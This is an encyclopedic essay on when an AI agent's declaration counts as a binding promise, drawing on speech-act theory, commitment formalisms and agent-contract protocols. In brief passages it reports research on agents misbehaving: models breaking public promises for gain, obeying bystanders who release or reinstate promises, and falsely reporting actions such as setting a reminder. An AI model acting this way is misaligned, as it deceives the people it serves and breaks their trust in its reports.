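# What Makes a Declaration by an AI Agent a Binding Commitment

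## What a commitment is and what "binding" can mean

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf by sending messages, running software tools, placing orders and negotiating with people or other agents. A declaration is a statement, in prose or in a data format, that the agent or someone it acts for will do something or refrain from it. For example, a support agent may write that it will look into a refund, or one firm's purchasing agent may accept another firm's delivery date. Some declarations create a commitment, which is an obligation that one party owes to another as the result of an act such as a promise. Many do not, and it is often unclear from the wording alone whether a declaration creates a commitment.

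Philosophers have argued about promises since antiquity, contract lawyers define them in their own way, and computer scientists have modelled commitments between programs for more than thirty years. The question has become practical because agents now trade with each other. In *PACT*, an experimental draft protocol for contracts between agents, Sharma (2026) notes that by late 2026 an agent can prove its identity, show whose authority it acts under, call another agent, log what happened and pay for the call. Sharma adds that none of the specifications behind those abilities specifies who owes whom, and how much, when the work is wrong.

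A small commercial case contains most of the difficulties. A data firm's agent tells a retailer's agent, "We'll clean your customer records by Friday." The retailer has 40,000 records, the price is €1,200, and the Friday is 11 December 2026. At three cents a record this is a routine job, and the sentence would be unremarkable between two people.

### Intending, predicting, planning and owing

The data firm's sentence could be a forecast, based on a short queue and the fact that jobs of this size usually take two days. It could also state an intention, repeat a line from the agent's internal task list, or put the data firm under an obligation to the retailer. The words are the same in every case, and the difference shows only if Friday passes and the records are still full of duplicates. If the sentence was a forecast, it was mistaken. If it stated an intention, the plan may have changed,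 and if it came from a task list, the step may never have run. Only if it was a commitment has the data firm failed to give the retailer something it owed.

J. L. Austin drew this line in *Other Minds* (1946). He argued that hoping, intending and fully intending lie on one scale, with fully intending at the top, and that promising is not on that scale. If a speaker only states an intention, the hearer decides whether to act on it according to how much faith he has in the speaker's resolution and chances of success. A promise entitles the hearer to act on it and to make promises of his own that depend on it. So if the data firm has promised, the retailer can promise its marketing agency a clean mailing list for the following week, but the retailer takes a risk in doing so if the firm has only announced an intention.

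Austin also argued that people can promise even though they cannot foresee the future. A speaker must be in a position to promise, meaning that the act is within her power, which depends on the present and the past. She needs only a belief about the future. General fallibility does not prevent her from promising, but a concrete reason to expect failure does. An unforeseeable power cut on Thursday would falsify a forecast that the records will be clean by Friday, but it would not show that the data firm had never promised.

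The word "commitment" can also mislead readers who come from AI research, because the field has used it for both sides of this distinction. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Empty Commitments* that it first meant an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and later a social relation between agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still uses the older sense, defining an intention as a "commitment structure" with a goal, a priority and a condition for how long it stays in force. An agent could have commitments of that kind if it were alone in the world, and could drop them without wronging anyone.

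Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, took it as a starting assumption that social commitments do not reduce to internal ones. He also held that one judges whether a commitment has met its conditions by looking at the world, unless the commitment is itself about somebody's state of mind. This is convenient for anyone dealing with language models. The retailer can check whether its records are clean without searching the data firm's model for an intention. (Whether a promise needs a promisor with intentions is a separate matter, on which theories of why promises bind disagree.)

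There is also a practical reason for the separation. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, analyse intent as a goal, a plan and a readiness to pursue the plan, and point out that no agent can transfer these to another. Obligations, however, can be transferred. In their example, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, the duty to decide on enrolment can pass from one physician to another as staffing changes, but each physician has to form her own intent to keep the patient safe. The data firm could likewise pass the cleaning job to a subcontractor, which would make its own plan.

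### The parts of a commitment

Singh writes a commitment as a relation with four places:

C(x, y, G, p)

Here x is the debtor, the party that owes the commitment, and y is the creditor, the party to which x owes it. G is the context group, whose norms apply and which settles disputes between the two. The last place, p, holds the discharge condition, the state of affairs that fulfils the commitment when it comes about. If the data firm's sentence does create a commitment, one way to write it is:

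C(data firm, retailer, G, the retailer's 40,000 customer records are clean by Friday 11 December 2026)

The formula means that the data firm owes it to the retailer, under the rules of a group G to which both belong, to have the retailer's 40,000 customer records clean by Friday 11 December 2026. G might be a trading platform or a legal system. Writing the formula already requires decisions that the original sentence left open. For instance, it makes the firm the debtor, although it was the agent that spoke.

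Small changes in the wording of the discharge condition produce different commitments. Singh contrasts a promise to make the sky green with a promise to make the sky appear green to the creditor. "The records are clean" and "the retailer accepts that the records are clean" differ in the same way, and a difficult retailer could block only the second, by refusing to accept the records. It also matters who the creditor is. The people in the database may gain most from correct addresses, but the data firm told them nothing, so it owes them nothing under this commitment.

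The formula does not require the creditor to know about the commitment. Singh imagines posting a letter that offers a student a research assistantship. On his account, he is committed once the letter is in the post. If it is lost, he avoids being held to the commitment only because nobody knows about it, and anyone who produced the letter could prove it. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi had also required that the creditor want the result and that both sides know she does. Singh objected that this is too strong for cases like the letter, and that mutual knowledge, in which each side knows that the other knows and so on without end, cannot be built into software. His objection has force for agents because they exchange messages that their principals, the people or organisations they act for, may never read. But whether the letter binds him also depends on G, since a common-law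 court would usually treat it as an offer that the sender may still withdraw.

Singh left time out of the notation for simplicity, so the Friday deadline has to be part of p. Tang and colleagues represent time separately. In their version, the debtor owes the creditor an action within a time window once some antecedent holds, unless something releases the debtor. For the record-cleaning job, a natural antecedent is the retailer handing over the records, which the agent's sentence did not mention. However, their version omits the context group, so neither notation covers everything the retailer would want to know.

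### Four senses of "binding"

FPF's *U.Commitment*, part of an online modelling framework, bans the word "binding" from its technical vocabulary for obligations because the word is overloaded. The complaint is fair, though a ban seems drastic. Someone who asks whether an agent's declaration is binding may want to know whether the debtor would wrong the creditor by not performing (morally owed), whether a court would give a remedy (legally enforceable), whether the declaration counts under the rules of some protocol or institution (valid), or whether the debtor could get out of it (hard to break). A declaration can be binding in any one of these senses without being binding in the other three.

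Suppose a woman promises her neighbour that she will water his plants while he is away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes such duties as voluntary and owed only to the person who received the promise, and says they seem to arise directly from the act of promising. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the result as a temporary authority, which here gives the neighbour a say over whether she waters the plants. Yet a court is unlikely to compensate him if the plants die, no protocol has registered the promise, and she can break it by staying at home. Thomas Hobbes remarked in the seventeenth century that nothing is more easily broken than a man's word. He also concluded that where no power exists to compel performance, any reasonable suspicion makes an agreement based on trust void, which counts against cleanly separating obligation from enforcement.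 But his argument calls for a state that stands over both parties, not a mechanism that enforces each promise, so it does not void her promise in a country with a government.

A commitment can be legally enforceable without being binding in any other sense, because courts go by what people show, not what they privately mean. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that Open Casebook reprints, defines a contract as a promise, or set of promises, for whose breach the law gives a remedy or whose performance it treats as a duty. It defines a promise as a display of intention that justifies the other side in understanding "that a commitment has been made". Suppose a shop owner, without meaning to sell, signs an offer to sell the shop to call a rival's bluff, and the rival reasonably takes it seriously and accepts. A court may well hold the owner to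 it. Anyone who agrees with Thomas Aquinas that a promise is an act of the will could say that the owner promised nothing. Other moralists would say that he owes the rival something for misleading him, so this example is less clear-cut than the one about the plants. Still, he has entered no protocol, and nothing physically prevents him from keeping the keys.

Protocol validity is the easiest sense of "binding" to separate from the others. A contract under Sharma's PACT is valid only if every required field is present, the buyer and seller are distinct, and both have signed with valid keys. Suppose two developers run their agents on a test copy of the system with play money, and the agents co-sign a contract for work that nobody wants. The contract would be valid, but nobody would be wronged if the work were never done, no court would enforce it, and the forfeit would be worthless. Using real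 money would not make a valid contract legally enforceable either. Sharma writes that the document "creates no cause of action", meaning that it gives nobody grounds to sue.

A declaration can be hard to break without being owed to anyone. Suppose the operator of the data firm's agent writes "this agent will not send files outside our systems" in a private note and removes the tool that would let it do so. The agent now cannot send the retailer's records to anyone, whatever instructions it receives. But nobody asked for this and nobody else knows of it, so there is no creditor. Singh's formula fits moral, legal and protocol obligations, with a different group in the place of G for each, but it does not fit a purely technical restriction like this one.

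Writers on agents often conflate the two ideas. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends "agent commitment devices" as a way for agents to make enforceable promises. One example is smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically when set conditions hold. "Enforceable" here means that a mechanism can enforce the promise without a court. Such mechanisms vary in how strongly they bind. In PACT's worked example, the seller posts a bond of 18 dollars in digital currency against a price of 180. The bond makes doing the job badly more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

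### What a formal declaration has to state

People who design formal declarations for agents want more than a verb in the future tense. Taken together, their proposals come to six elements.

| Element | What it settles | Words for it in "We'll clean your customer records by Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Who will act, and for whom | "We" |
| Domain of effect | Whose rules decide whether the declaration changes what anyone owes | None |
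| Scope and targets | Which actions, on which people, objects or records | "clean your customer records" |
| Time bounds | When performance falls due and how long the declaration stands | "by Friday" |
| Required capabilities | Which tools, permissions and running time the agent needs | None |
| Evidence and audit | Which records would show it kept or broken, and who writes them | None |

This list combines elements from several sources. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes a check on high-risk agent actions before they run, comes close to the full list. It requires every proposed action to specify its actor, operation, target, parameters, declared effects and scope of authority, with evidence and time as separate inputs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) covers evidence most fully, requiring a checkable claim to identify the policy it concerns, its scope, the records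 that would settle it and who writes those records. Designers most often leave out capability. Tang and colleagues make it central, because a chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot send a reminder tomorrow. PACT has required fields for the parties, the task, the deadline and the method of verification, but none for whether the seller can do the work, so the seller's bond has to cover that risk.

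The proposals differ most over what follows when an element is missing. Under PACT's rules, a contract that lacks a required field is not valid. Under FPF, a commitment with no provision for checking it is still a commitment, but by default a non-auditable one. Singh's formula omits time, yet he still calls the result a commitment. When the missing element is capability, Tang and colleagues speak of an "empty commitment", which could mean that the user has a defective commitment or none. Austin noticed the same uncertainty in ordinary speech. When someone has promised the manifestly impossible, people say both "you did promise" and "you can't have promised", and Austin thought the hesitation concerned only how to word the reproach.

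If a missing element means that no commitment exists, nobody owes the retailer clean records on Friday. If the element matters only for use, the data firm does owe them, but the retailer cannot safely rely on getting them or prove a breach. Any test for a binding declaration therefore has to specify whether each of the six elements is needed for a commitment to exist or only for it to be usable. The answer may also depend on the sense of "binding". For example, a PACT contract without a deadline is invalid, but the woman next door has promised to water the plants even if she didn't name a day.

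## Whether the words amount to a promise

The most direct way to create a commitment is to promise, so a person assessing a declaration can first ask whether its words make a promise. Promising is a speech act, something a speaker does by speaking, as an umpire puts a batsman out by calling "out". Speech acts whose point is to bind the speaker to a future action, such as promises and pledges, are called commissives. The content of a sentence does not determine which act it performs. Searle (1965) points out in *What is a Speech Act?* that a speaker can ask whether John will leave the room, predict that he will, order him to or wish that he would, all with the same content (John leaving the room).

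### Misfires and abuses

*How to Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962) divides the ways that acts performed by speaking, such as promising, go wrong into misfires and abuses. In a misfire, the speaker does not perform the act. Someone who smashes a bottle against a ship and announces its name without having been appointed to do so has not named the ship, and someone who announces a bet after the race is over has not bet. In an abuse, the speaker performs the act but lacks the intentions that belong to it or does not behave accordingly afterwards. Someone who says "I promise" without intending to keep his word has still promised.

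Misfires happen when no accepted procedure exists, when the person or the circumstances are wrong for it, or when the parties carry it out incorrectly or incompletely. Austin gives the example of a speaker who says "my house" when he owns two. If the retailer keeps one customer database for its shops and another for its website, "your customer records" has the same flaw. Austin also set aside an actor's words on stage as hollow in their own way, and an agent negotiating in a test run is in much the same position. He warned that the boundaries between these failures are often arbitrary. The boundary between misfire and abuse matters most in practice, because the retailer can demand performance after an abuse but not after a misfire.

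### Searle's conditions for promising

Searle tried to list every condition a speaker must meet to make a promise. He considered only explicit promises and admitted that his list covers only the central cases. AI agents seldom write "I promise", so the list is a guide for them rather than a definition. Some of the conditions apply to any serious speech, such as that both sides know the language and that the speaker is not joking or under duress. Four kinds of condition are specific to promising.

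Under Searle's **propositional content** rule, a speaker who promises must attribute a future act to himself. He cannot promise to have done something, or that someone else will do something, though he can promise to see that they do. The act can also be refraining from something, such as sharing a file. Searle's other rules apply only if this one is met, so there is no promise without it. A shop's agent that writes "your bank will refund you on Monday" has at most made a prediction.

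Searle's preparatory conditions require that the hearer want the act done, that the speaker believe she does, and that it not be obvious to both that the speaker would do it anyway. A lecturer who "promises" to fail a lazy student has issued a warning or a threat, and a happily married man who promises not to desert his wife next week will worry her. Searle is less clear about whether a promise that fails these conditions still binds. He calls it defective, which suggests that it is still a promise, but he also orders his rules so that the words create an obligation only if the preparatory rules hold. The strict reading, on which no obligation arises, fits the lecturer's case, since the student does not want to hold him to it. It fits poorly when the speaker would obviously do the act anyway. Suppose the data firm routinely cleans every client's records each Friday, and promises to clean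 the retailer's. The promise adds little, but the retailer could reasonably complain if the routine changed, so it seems better to treat this as a defective promise that still binds.

Searle's **sincerity condition** requires the speaker to intend to do the act, which he takes to include believing it possible. If the speaker lacks that intention, Searle still counts the words as a promise, but an insincere one.

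Searle's essential condition for a promise is that the speaker intends his words to place him under an obligation. His example of someone who lacks that intention is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who never promised to marry the woman who thought he had. The condition may be too strict. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* describes someone who borrows his brother's baseball glove and promises to look after it, only to put his brother's mind at ease. He foresees that he will be under an obligation but does not intend it, and he has surely promised. A safer condition would be that the speaker presents his words as binding. This is also easier to apply to language models, whose capacity to intend anything is disputed.

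### Insincere promises

Searle revised the sincerity condition to allow for insincere promises, so that the speaker need not intend to do the act but must take responsibility for intending it. The evidence is that it is absurd to say "I promise to do it, but I do not intend to." Austin cited Euripides' Hippolytus, who protests that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. If promising were an inner act that the words merely report, this would be a good excuse, and anyone who wanted to escape a bet could use it too. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* reaches the same result by arguing that a promise expresses a resolution, an unusually firm intention, and that whoever publicly expresses a resolution takes on its commitments whether or not he has formed it.

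*Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act* disagrees, and concludes that in a normal act of promising, a speaker who does not intend to do what he says has not promised. On this view, a traveller who borrows money in a remote town, says he promises to repay it without intending to, and disappears has deceived the lenders but broken no promise to them. It seems more natural to say that he also broke a promise. So if the data firm knew its queue was full until the following week and had its agent write "by Friday" anyway, the firm still owes the retailer clean records by Friday, provided the sentence was otherwise a promise. The retailer does not have to prove what anyone intended.

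### Uptake and acceptance

Austin thought that a speaker has normally promised only if someone, perhaps the promisee, heard her and understood her as promising. He called this uptake. Without it, he said, it is doubtful whether she really promised, and one might hold that she only tried to. Uptake differs from acceptance, which requires the hearer to agree. Philosophers disagree about whether a promise needs acceptance.

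*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* treats the promisee's acceptance as essential, and uses it to distinguish promising to run a marathon with a friend from announcing in her presence that one has resolved to run it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert goes further. As Salice and Massin (2025) explain her account in *So Close and Yet So Far*, a promise is a joint commitment that both parties create by openly expressing their readiness. Salice and Massin reject this account and, following the early twentieth-century writer Adolf Reinach, argue that a promise does not always need acceptance. (Singh's lost letter does not even need uptake, since it commits its sender before anyone reads it.) Gilbert's and Reinach's views differ when the promisee hears the promise and says nothing. If a woman tells her neighbour that she will water his plants and he walks on without answering, she owes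 it to him on Reinach's view but not on Gilbert's.

When programs exchange messages, delivery, uptake and acceptance can each leave separate evidence. An automatic receipt shows only that the message arrived. The closest equivalent to uptake is that the retailer's agent treats the message as a commitment rather than a status update, for instance by recording that the data firm owes clean records on Friday. Acceptance would be a reply that counts as acceptance under rules the two sides share, from an agent with the authority to give it. Acceptance is easy to identify in Sharma's PACT protocol, because both parties must sign, but harder to identify in ordinary prose. If a language model answers nearly every message with "Great, thanks!", that reply is weak evidence that its principal accepted anything.

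Roman law solved this problem with a form of promise made by question and answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the jurist Gaius: "Will you convey? I will convey." The promisee asks the question, so the terms come from the party who would otherwise have to accept them, and the promisor repeats the verb in the answer. Two agents could do the same in a pair of messages.

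### Sorting what an agent writes

Searching an agent's output for the word "promise" is not a reliable way to find its promises. People can promise without using the word, sometimes just by nodding. They also use the word for other things, as when someone accused of theft replies "I promise you I didn't", which Searle reads as an emphatic denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that someone who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in her sleep has not promised anything.

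For their experiment on promises that agents cannot keep, Tang and colleagues listed which statements to count as promises and which to exclude. They counted only statements the agent makes in its own words, not emails or stories it drafts for the user, and only those about acts after the turn, meaning after the agent hands control back. The table presents their lists as questions to ask in order, stopping at the first "yes". All the examples except the prediction are theirs.

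| Question | If yes, it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it report something as already done? | A report | "Reminder set for 9am." |
| Does it describe a step within the current turn? | Narration of a plan | "Let me check that." (a tool call follows) |
| Does it only invite more contact? | A polite closing | "Feel free to ask anytime." |
| Does it state only what the agent is able to do? | A capability statement | "I can help you set reminders." |
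| Does it state only what is likely to happen? | A prediction | "The records will probably be clean by Friday." |
| Does it leave the addressee to decide whether the agent acts? | An offer | "Want me to draft the reminder text?" |
| Does the agent undertake to act if something else happens first? | A conditional promise | "Once you send the file, I'll review it." |
| Does the agent undertake to act, with no such condition? | A promise | "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." |

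An offer can look like a conditional promise, but only the promise binds the agent before the user responds. An agent that asks "Want me to draft it?" owes nothing until the user says yes. If it says "Once you send the file, I'll review it," it has already committed to the review, although the review isn't due until the user sends the file.

The wording alone can still mislead. "Yes, we can" literally states a capability, but it may well be a promise if the question was "Can you do this for us by Friday?" Tang and colleagues had a language model apply their rules, and people checked a sample of its work. When the model flagged a reply as containing a promise, the people agreed 94% of the time, but it found only 69% of the replies in which they saw one. It did far worse on chat logs from 2023 and 2024, where people confirmed only 7 of the 49 promises they checked. Most of the false alarms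 were promises inside text that the user had asked for, or narration of the reply itself. Automatic screening of an agent's messages is therefore likely to miss some promises and to flag some text that isn't a promise.

Some hedges reduce what the speaker promises, and others leave no promise. A speaker who says "I'll try to clean your records by Friday" promises only effort. Austin listed a similar phrase, "I shall do my best to", among those that mark a promise. A firm that says it will try breaks its word if it never opens the file, but not if it works on it all week and misses the deadline. "We'll do it unless we get a better offer" leaves no promise. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* has a similar case, in which someone "promises" to go to a friend's show but adds that her plans may change if something better comes along. "We're planning to" only states an intention. Austin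 listed declarations of intention among the commissives, but he said they differ from undertakings and questioned whether the two belong together.

"Reminder set" has no future verb. Tang and colleagues class it as a report, which is false if no tool call in that turn set a reminder. A false report is wrong as soon as the agent makes it, whereas a promise to remind someone at nine is not broken until nine. They also class "I've passed your request on to the team" as a report, but "I've noted your request and will pass it on" as a promise. This distinction works for their purposes, but a report can also imply a promise. A hotel clerk who says "You're booked in for Friday" cannot claim on Friday that she was only describing what was on her screen. Where the company behind the agent also runs the reminder service, it seems fair to read "Reminder set" as both a report that the entry exists and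 an implied promise that the reminder will arrive.

### The record-cleaning sentence

"We'll clean your customer records by Friday" can be a promise, depending on the rest of the exchange. It attributes a future act to "we", which meets Searle's content condition if the agent can speak for the data firm. The retailer presumably wants the work done. The sentence goes beyond stating an ability, with no hedge such as "probably" or "try". It also doesn't report finished work or describe a step within the current turn.

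If the sentence appears on a sales page under "Sign up today", it is an offer, and the data firm owes nothing until the retailer accepts. In a weekly status report on a job already under contract, it is probably a forecast of progress, and any obligation comes from the contract. If it answers a request from the retailer's agent, and the two sides have agreed on a price of €1,200, it is most naturally a conditional promise, because the firm cannot start until it has the records. Once the retailer sends the file, the firm must finish the cleaning by Friday.

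The retailer's agent can ask whether the words are a promise instead of leaving this to interpretation. In Austin's example, a hearer responds to "I shall be there" by asking "Is that a promise?", and the speaker may answer yes, or that he only intends to be there, or that he merely foresees it. The retailer's agent can use the Roman form and ask, "Will you clean our 40,000 customer records by Friday 11 December for €1,200?" If the data firm replies "We will", it will find it hard to claim later that it was only making a forecast.

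## Whether an AI agent can be the one who promises

If the data firm's agent answers the retailer's question with "We will", it uses the words of a promise, but it may not have promised anything. A parrot that had learned those words would owe the retailer nothing. A clerk who wrote them for her employer would commit her employer but probably not herself. The agent might be like the parrot, the clerk, or a sole trader who promises on his own account. Which comparison fits depends partly on why promises bind, because each explanation requires something different of the promisor.

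### Why promises bind, and what the promisor needs

Some philosophers hold that promising is a normative power, an ability to change what one owes by communicating the intention to do so. In the eighteenth century, David Hume mocked an older version of this idea by comparing it to transubstantiation, in which a form of words supposedly changes the nature of an object. Modern defenders answer that the power isn't mysterious if people have good reason to want it. They disagree about what that reason is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and the disagreement matters a good deal for whether a machine can promise.

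Joseph Raz argued that the power to promise is valuable because it gives people more control over their lives. They can commit themselves to others, and so cooperate and form relationships that depend on trust. A language model has no life to shape in this sense, so Raz's argument is no reason to think it has the power to promise. Raz also allowed that institutions have such powers, for somewhat different reasons. One could try to extend this to AI agents, since trade might go better if they could bind themselves. But trade goes just as well if the agent binds the data firm, which already has the power.

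David Owens instead bases promising on the promisee's interests. People often want the authority to decide what someone else does, not only to know what she will do. If a friend promises a man a lift home, he gains the right to require it of her. This account suits AI agents better, because the retailer can want authority over the agent's work whether or not the agent has any interests. However, the agent would have to respond to the retailer's authority in particular, and current models are bad at this. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that smaller models went on keeping promises after the creditor had released them, while larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models reinstated a promise when a bystander told them to. Such an agent follows instructions without regard to who has the right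 to give them. This seems fixable, since stating the rule about who may release a promise helped, and an agent can keep its own record of which promises are in force.

Owens also requires the promisor to communicate an intention to bind itself, and on his view, whether an AI agent can promise probably depends on this requirement. The case of the borrowed baseball glove counts against the requirement, because the borrower foresees an obligation without aiming at one. Owens could reply that the borrower at least knows he is taking on an obligation, as someone who signs a lease to get the keys knows that he will owe rent. It is much harder to establish whether a model knows that it is taking on an obligation. Seana Shiffrin's version of the theory makes it even harder to count an AI agent as a promisor. She holds that people need the power to promise in order to conduct close relationships under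 conditions of equal respect, and it is hard to see a purchasing agent as a party to such a relationship.

Conventionalists explain promises by a social practice, much as the rules of baseball make it possible to hit a home run. John Rawls stated the central rule of the practice, that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excuses apply. He added that a promise must be voluntary and deliberate, but a community could presumably relax that requirement and let software make promises. Rawls's reason for obeying the rule is harder to apply to the agent. He argued that fairness requires people to do their part in a just institution if they have accepted its benefits or used it to further their own interests. The data firm gets the €1,200 and perhaps another order, while the agent gets nothing that counts as a benefit to it, so the firm is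 the free rider if the records stay dirty.

In Hume's version, people keep their word because they see that doing so serves their interests, and a moral sentiment later reinforces this motive. An agent whose public rating decides whether anyone hires it might show something like the self-interested motive, though the firm would still be the one losing income. T. M. Scanlon objected that conventionalists misidentify the victim, since breaking a promise mainly wrongs the promisee, not everyone who benefits from the practice. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace replied with a hybrid theory, in which the practice explains the obligation and the promisee's disappointed trust explains why the breach wrongs her in particular. This answers Scanlon fairly well, but it doesn't help the case that an agent can promise, because the obligation still comes from a practice that benefits the firm rather than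 the agent.

Scanlon's own theory starts from the expectations that promises create. His Principle F applies when a speaker intentionally leads a hearer to expect him to do something, knows that she wants to be assured of it, aims to give her that assurance, and has good reason to believe that he has done so. The hearer must also know all this. The speaker must intend her to know it and know that she does, and she must know that he knows. If all these conditions hold, he is obligated to do what he led her to expect, unless she consents to his not doing it or he has a special justification.

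This is a lot of knowledge about other people's knowledge, and *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) denies that language models have any. It argues that models cannot learn or understand causal relations, and that understanding other minds means having a causal theory of them. The first premise is the weak one, because a coding agent that changes one line, reruns a failing test and works out what caused the failure seems to be learning about causes. Models also do fairly well on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. They may use a different mechanism from humans, but that doesn't matter for Principle F, which concerns only what the speaker knows.

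A more serious obstacle is that Scanlon derives the principle from a duty not to manipulate people unfairly. The agent can acquire a promissory obligation from that duty only if it can have the duty, so it would already have to be subject to morality. The firm is a better candidate, but it may not meet the conditions either, because whoever set up the agent last spring did not intend this retailer to expect this job by this Friday.

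Critics also complain that expectation theories are circular. The retailer's natural reason for expecting clean records is that the other side has an obligation to provide them, but on these theories the obligation doesn't exist until the retailer expects them. With a machine, the retailer can easily avoid this circularity by basing its expectation on the share of earlier jobs that the agent finished on time. But the promise then does little more than a well-supported forecast would. An agent with a terrible record would also owe nothing, since nobody would expect anything of it. Scanlon discussed the human equivalent, a profligate friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one, and most people think he still has to keep it.

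If a promise is a joint commitment, as Margaret Gilbert holds, each side's open expression of readiness must be common knowledge between them, and each must then do what it can to bring the result about. Gilbert treats the resulting obligations as a kind of their own, so an agent might not have to be a moral agent first. Two agents that exchange signed messages come close to meeting her conditions, if a record that both can read is a good enough substitute for common knowledge, which Singh thought software could not have. (Stephen Darwall's related theory is stricter, because it assumes that the parties could already make claims on each other before any promise, as persons can.)

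One objection is that two vending machines could also exchange signed messages. Gilbert could reply that a vending machine either dispenses the drink or jams, and cannot do its best to carry out a shared plan. An agent that switches to another address-checking service when the first is down is closer to what she describes. On her account, whether an AI agent can promise therefore depends on whether openly expressing readiness is enough, or whether the agent must actually be ready.

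Alida Liberman argues in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that expressing a resolution binds even a speaker who has not formed one. Her theory might therefore allow a machine to promise even if no mental state lies behind its words. Part of her argument is that people cannot read minds, so it would be unfair to make hearers work out which utterances are sincere. She also points to forgiveness. If Betty tells Anna that she forgives her for missing their anniversary dinner, Betty has to stop blaming Anna, even if she said it only to avoid conflict. The fairness argument applies at least as strongly to language models, since most users cannot inspect them.

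But Liberman adds that a promisor must recognise that she is promising. In her example, someone tells her personal trainer that she has resolved to lift weights five times a week, provided the trainer agrees to work with her. The trainer agrees, but there is no promise, because neither of them regards the statement as one. Tang and colleagues used a model to label promises in agents' replies and found that it could identify many of them. It is uncertain whether this ability amounts to recognising that one is making a promise.

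It is also unclear what counts as expressing a resolution. A con man who promises to repay a loan only pretends to have resolved to repay it, but he could have done so, whereas a recorded announcement can't resolve to do anything. If only things capable of resolving can express a resolution, Liberman's theory doesn't avoid the question of whether models have mental states. She could reply that hearers need to take words at face value in either case, but then the recording would owe them something too. Even if a model does qualify, the obligation she explains is weak. It is the obligation that remains when nobody expects anything and breaking the promise would do no harm, as when a passenger on a delayed plane promises a stranger to write a bad review of the airline.

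### Whether language models perform speech acts

All of this assumes that a model's words are speech acts. *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them* (Gubelmann, 2024) argues that they are not. Speaking is a way of acting, acting requires intentions, and in Gubelmann's view language models have none. His test for intention is whether it makes sense to distinguish a system's malfunctioning from its doing the wrong thing on purpose. If a chatbot gives someone hopeless advice on hunting deer, he thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it was trying to protect the deer. He does not claim that the words are meaningless. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) reports that he argued elsewhere that models can learn the norms of language use from the traces those norms leave in training data.

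The test is a good one, but it is no longer clear that models fail it. Tang and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models in strategic settings broke public promises for gain. It is natural to call this breaking a promise on purpose, and it differs from forgetting the promise or crashing before the deadline. Gubelmann could answer that the goal still came from outside. He follows Kant in separating mechanisms such as watches, which serve purposes that their makers gave them, from organisms, which maintain themselves and so have goals of their own. That may be a reasonable account of having one's own goals, but it is doubtful that promising requires them. A company's founders decide what it is for, and it makes promises all day. (It does so through people, however, so the comparison shows only that a promisor's purposes can come from someone else.)

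Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, look for a middle position on whether chatbots can assert, that is, state something as true. They support the view that chatbots can by pointing out that much of what chatbots write serves to inform people, and that chatbots defend, explain and retract their statements much as people do. The case against is that chatbots may not understand their own words, may lack beliefs and intentions, may not keep track of what their hearers think, and may fall outside the norms that govern assertion. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions", by analogy with how humans develop the ability to assert.

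They do not extend this to promises, but one could. A four-year-old who promises to feed the cat has done more than say words, and her parents may well hold her to it while also checking that the cat has been fed. Many people seem to treat a chatbot's promises this way. The idea is of little use to a retailer that has agreed to pay €1,200 and needs to know whether anyone owes it clean records, because a "proto-promise" leaves that open.

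Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, are stricter, holding that something can assert only if its hearers can sanction it. As Williams and Bayne describe this view, hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Some models may meet the first two conditions, since developers train them on human ratings. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is good or bad for a current model. They compare such a model to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button. The complaints make the thermometer more accurate but do not punish it.

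Promises seem to need this condition at least as much as assertions do. When a seller forfeits its bond under Sharma's PACT protocol, the model that did the bad work loses nothing. The model may also be unable to make amends. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz note that apologies express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, and they give reasons to think that chatbots are not the kind of moral agent that can apologise. Whatever it intends, a promisor is a poor candidate for a debtor if it can't lose anything by breaking a promise or make amends afterwards.

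### Proxies and the speech act responsibility gap

Someone can accept all these objections and still hold that the data firm has promised. In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel argued that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody at all. In his model case, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour, and the request she makes there is his. In 2022 Mitchell Green and Jan Michel similarly treated what such systems produce as proxy speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertions, though only as a supplement to their main argument.

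Williams and Bayne object that a proxy normally has an obvious principal, as the daughter does, whereas a typical chatbot has none. This objection has some force against Green and Michel, because holding a model's engineers to its promises is a bit like holding a clerk's old school to the orders she takes. It has less force where a firm uses an agent to answer its own customers, as the data firm does.

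Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the proxy view fails even for some agents with a company behind them. A responsibility gap occurs when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible but there is no suitable candidate, usually because nobody controlled or could have predicted what a learning machine did. Löhr thinks that promises by chatbots create a special kind of gap. A promisor answers to the promisee, rather than to the whole community as a driver who negligently causes a crash does, so the gap in Löhr's cases is the lack of anyone who answers to the particular person the chatbot addressed.

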